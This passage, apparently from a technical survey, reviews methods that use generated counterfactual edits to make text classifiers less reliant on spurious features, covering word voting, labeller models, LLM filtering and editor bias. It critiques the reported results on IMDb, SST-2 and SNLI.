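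The IMDb scores are hard to interpret. With the edits from program A, ECF raised BERT's accuracy on original reviews from 55.1% to 80.4%, but RoBERTa's only from 61.7% to 61.9%. The same RoBERTa model scored about 90% on Amazon and Yelp. A classifier that can judge product reviews should do better than that on film reviews from its own training source, so the test set or its labels may be faulty. ECF also lowered BERT's accuracy on edited test reviews, by 8.3 points with program A and 10.2 with program B. Fan and colleagues explain neither pattern. The gains on the three outside datasets are better evidence, but they come from models trained on the same data.

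### Voting on which word is causal

Generated edits can also help without serving as training examples. Choi and colleagues use them only to decide which word in a text determines its label.

1. A classifier trained on the task ranks words by the size of its loss gradient for each word, summed over the texts that contain it.
2. BERT, which has not seen the task, suggests four replacements for the highest-ranked word. To keep the suggestions close in meaning, the program only half hides the original word from BERT.
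3. The classifier labels the four resulting sentences. If two fall in each class, the program treats the word as causal. Otherwise it tries the next word on the list.
4. The program replaces the causal word with a marker for a hidden word to make the negative, and hides a different word to make the positive. A triplet loss with a margin of 1 then trains the model alongside cross-entropy.

The negative needs no label because hiding "boring" in "the movie was boring" makes the sentiment impossible to determine. A wrong prediction in step 3 can therefore only make the program hide the wrong word. The selected words look sensible in the published examples. In a review with the phrase "celebrity cameos do not automatically equal laughs", the gradient alone selected "celebrity" and the vote selected "not".

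Voting only partly removes random errors. Suppose no replacement changes the true label and the classifier mislabels one sentence in ten at random. A single replacement would wrongly mark the word as causal 10% of the time. The vote makes the same mistake only when exactly two of four predictions are wrong, which happens about 5% of the time. If the classifier is biased, its errors are not independent, and voting offers less protection.

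Choi and colleagues trained BERT on the 1,707 original IMDb reviews and tested it on their human-edited versions. The table also covers natural language inference, where they trained on the SNLI originals and tested on human edits. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Method | Edited reviews | Edited sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with cross-entropy only | 89.3 ± 2.0 | 52.7 ± 2.3 |
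| Hide the top word, no check | 91.9 ± 0.2 | 53.2 ± 1.9 |
| Check with one replacement | 90.9 ± 0.7 | 53.0 ± 1.8 |
| Vote over four replacements | 92.6 ± 1.3 | 54.5 ± 2.1 |

The vote did best, but it beat no check by only 0.7 points on reviews and 1.3 on inference, which is within the variation between runs. A single check did slightly worse than none, which fits the idea that one unreliable prediction adds noise. The evidence from new domains is a little stronger. The vote was best or tied for best in all eight tests that trained on one source and tested on another. For example, when trained on SST-2 and tested on food reviews, it scored 84.3%, against 81.3% for plain BERT. Generating and checking the replacements took about five extra hours for SST-2.

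### Labelling an edit by comparing it with its original

Balashankar and colleagues use the pairing signal to correct labels before training. Their generator, Polyjuice, makes eight types of edit, such as negation, insertion and changes of quantity, but it does not determine the new label. People label 100 of the 1,000 generated edits. A second RoBERTa classifier, the labeller, learns from these to predict an edit's label given the original text, the original label and the edited text. It can therefore learn that adding "supposed to be" reverses praise. A stronger version also receives the main classifier's predictions for both texts. The labeller then labels the other 900 edits.

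The program also selects edits the labeller is uncertain about, and in the best version it adjusts the generator to produce more of them. The main classifier trains on all 1,000 edits with the ordinary loss. The pairing signal affects the labels but is not part of that loss.

The table gives error rates in per cent for a sentiment classifier trained on SST-2 and tested elsewhere, so lower is better.

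| Source of the edits' labels | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits used | 9.2 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| Original's label, reversed for negations | 11.3 | 15.9 | 21.5 | 15.4 |
| Main classifier's own prediction | 9.3 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 15.5 |
| Labeller trained on random pairs | 10.4 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 17.2 |
| Labeller trained on true pairs | 8.0 | 14.3 | 18.1 | 14.2 |
| True pairs, with predictions and selected edits | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

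Giving each edited text the same label as its original made the classifier worse on all four datasets than using no edits. This is the clearest measurement here of how much label noise harms pooled training on text, although the share of wrong labels is unknown. Labeling the edits with the main classifier's own predictions did not help either, since it labels an unfamiliar edit according to whatever it already relies on.

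The labeller trained on true pairs reduced the error everywhere. It did better than the labeller trained on random pairs, which suggests that the relation between the texts is informative, but the two also had different training data, because the random pairs came from the original dataset and included no human-labelled edits. Much of the final improvement came from selecting the edits. On Amazon, labels from true pairs lowered the error by 1.9 points, and adding the predictions and the selection lowered it by another 5.2. The size of the overall gain is uncertain, because the abstract gives reductions in error of 14% to 21%, whereas the table implies 22% to 36%.

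The labeller also extended human judgements to types of edit it had not seen. When Balashankar and colleagues left one type out of the labeller's training data, the main classifier's error on that type stayed between 1.5% and 2.5%. When they left the type out of the main classifier's training as well, the error rose to between 5% and 13%. The classifier therefore still needs examples of each type, as Joshi and He found with human edits.

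### Filtering with a language model

More recent pipelines use a language model to check each edit. In *UNMASK*, GPT-4o makes an edit meant to preserve the label, a short program checks that the suspected spurious feature is gone, and Qwen3-32B, a model from a different developer, judges whether the label still holds. If Qwen3-32B rejects the edit, GPT-4o tries again with feedback and a record of its earlier attempts.

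In a manual audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept their label. Qwen3-32B's labels matched the human majority on 80.3% of 1,350 inference examples. This figure probably understates its accuracy on ordinary edits, because the examples came from a dataset of items on which people often disagree.

A 6% error rate is low for pooled training but could matter for a paired loss. If 6% of the flips in a PairCFR sentiment batch of eight pairs had failed, 39% of batches would contain at least one failed flip. In each of those batches, the failed flip could receive most of the contrastive push for a few anchors. Choosing the temperature carefully therefore still matters, even with better filters.

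A model that filters edited pairs also applies its own definition of the label. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025), two language models judge each edited premise, and the program keeps it only if both approve. Both are told to treat the premise as a complete description of the scene, so anything it does not mention is absent. Under that rule, a woman on a cellphone has no boyfriend if the premise does not mention one, and a hypothesis about her boyfriend that SNLI labels neutral becomes a contradiction. The two judges can therefore agree on a label that differs from SNLI's, and one of them is the same model that wrote the edits.

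### Editors that guess the context

An editor can introduce a bias even if every pair is correct. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) considers a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful. Helpfulness depends on what the review tells the reader about the product, so the reviewer's sentiment is a spurious feature. An editor should rewrite each review as if the reviewer had felt the opposite way, and keep the label.

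Generating the right edit is difficult because the same tone can have different causes. Suppose nine in ten reviewers write in a positive tone about products they like and a negative tone about products they dislike. The tenth is sarcastic, and writes in a positive tone about products they dislike and a neutral tone about products they like. Had the writer of a positive review felt the opposite way about the product, a sincere reviewer would have written a negative review and a sarcastic one a neutral review.

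An editor that assumes the most likely explanation always writes the negative version, because 90% of positive reviews are sincere. The model learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but the pairs don't constrain how it treats neutral ones, so sentiment can still affect its predictions. Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing this way never imposes more invariance than considering every context, and can impose less. The result applies to human annotators as well as programs.

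Checking each pair for errors would not reveal this problem, because every pair is a valid edit with the right label. They propose either sampling the context according to its probability, so that about one positive review in ten gets a neutral counterpart, or suggesting contexts to human editors. The argument is theoretical, and they did not measure how much the bias harms a real classifier's performance. It is still a second reason, besides unedited causal features, to prefer varied edits to many edits of the most likely kind.

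### Generation pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Even with better generators, researchers have not always used the pairing signal in training. SALAD (Bae et al., 2025) trains on generated edits with a triplet loss, but three other pipelines from this period do not use a paired loss.

Jin and colleagues deliberately give up minimal edits. A language model splits a text into short statements of subject, predicate and object. Several classifiers identify the words that most affect their predictions. The program treats a word as important to the label if most classifiers identify it, and as spurious if only some do. The language model changes the statements that contain important words, leaves those with spurious words alone, and writes a new text from the result. The program also shuffles and deletes some of the remaining statements for variety. Training pools the original and new texts and uses the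 ordinary loss.

This loss suits the edits because the extra changes that would mislead gradient supervision do little harm in pooled training. But if every classifier has learned that "horror" signals a bad review, the word counts as important in the vote, and the edit may remove it when it should break its link to the label. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively evaluate the accuracy of the edits.

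They report that training with their edits raised BERT's accuracy on human-edited IMDb reviews from 52.3% to 87.2%. The baseline is suspiciously low, since BERT trained without edits scored 85.5% on edited reviews in Fan and colleagues' experiments and 89.3% in Choi and colleagues'. A weak baseline may therefore account for much of the 35-point gain. On SNLI, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.8%, compared with 75.6% for an earlier automatic method.

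Román Jaimes targets phrases that predict the label in natural language inference. To score each two-word phrase, the program multiplies the logarithm of its count with a label by the logarithm of how much more common that label is when the phrase appears. "Nobody is" ranks first for contradiction; it occurs 1,784 times in SNLI, always under that label. A language model then edits the premise so that the same hypothesis needs a different label. In the resulting pairs, "nobody is" appears equally often under two labels.

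The training set has 14,631 such pairs. Fine-tuning the pretrained model ELECTRA-Small on these alone lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Balanced sampling, which mixes the pairs with an equal number of ordinary examples redrawn for each pass, kept it at 88.4%. Both versions apply the ordinary loss to single texts, so the method is pooled training with a controlled mixture.

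On 468 generated test pairs, the model started with an accuracy of 81.6% and a pair consistency of 63.5%. Román Jaimes reads this gap as evidence that the model was often right for the wrong reasons. The consistency was close to 63.2%, the lowest possible at that accuracy, so nearly every error fell in a different pair, as one would expect if the model often ignored the premise and gave both members of a pair the same answer. After training, accuracy was 90.3% and consistency was 81.0%, again close to the minimum of 80.6%. The 17.5-point rise in consistency is thus about twice the 8.7-point rise in accuracy and adds little separate evidence.

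Consistency improved slightly relative to the level expected if correct answers were placed at random, from about three points below that level to half a point below. The test pairs came from the same generator and judges as the training pairs, and Román Jaimes did not test on human edits or on another dataset. The result therefore shows that the model learned this kind of edit, but not how much more robust it became in general.

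*UNMASK* uses its generated pairs to test a classifier, not to train it. It measures how much the classifier's probability for a label falls when an edit removes a suspected spurious feature. If the average fall is significant and larger than 0.03, the classifier is counted as using the feature. On the MNLI data, BERT used nine of ten suspected features and RoBERTa six. Separate methods then reduce the classifier's reliance on these features by reweighting or rebalancing ordinary training examples. The best method raised BERT's accuracy on a word-overlap test by 12.6 points, to 65.0%.

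Wrong edits can still distort the diagnosis. If 6% of the edits accidentally changed the label, a classifier that ignored the feature but correctly predicted the new labels could show an average fall of up to 0.06, twice the threshold. It would then appear to rely on the feature.
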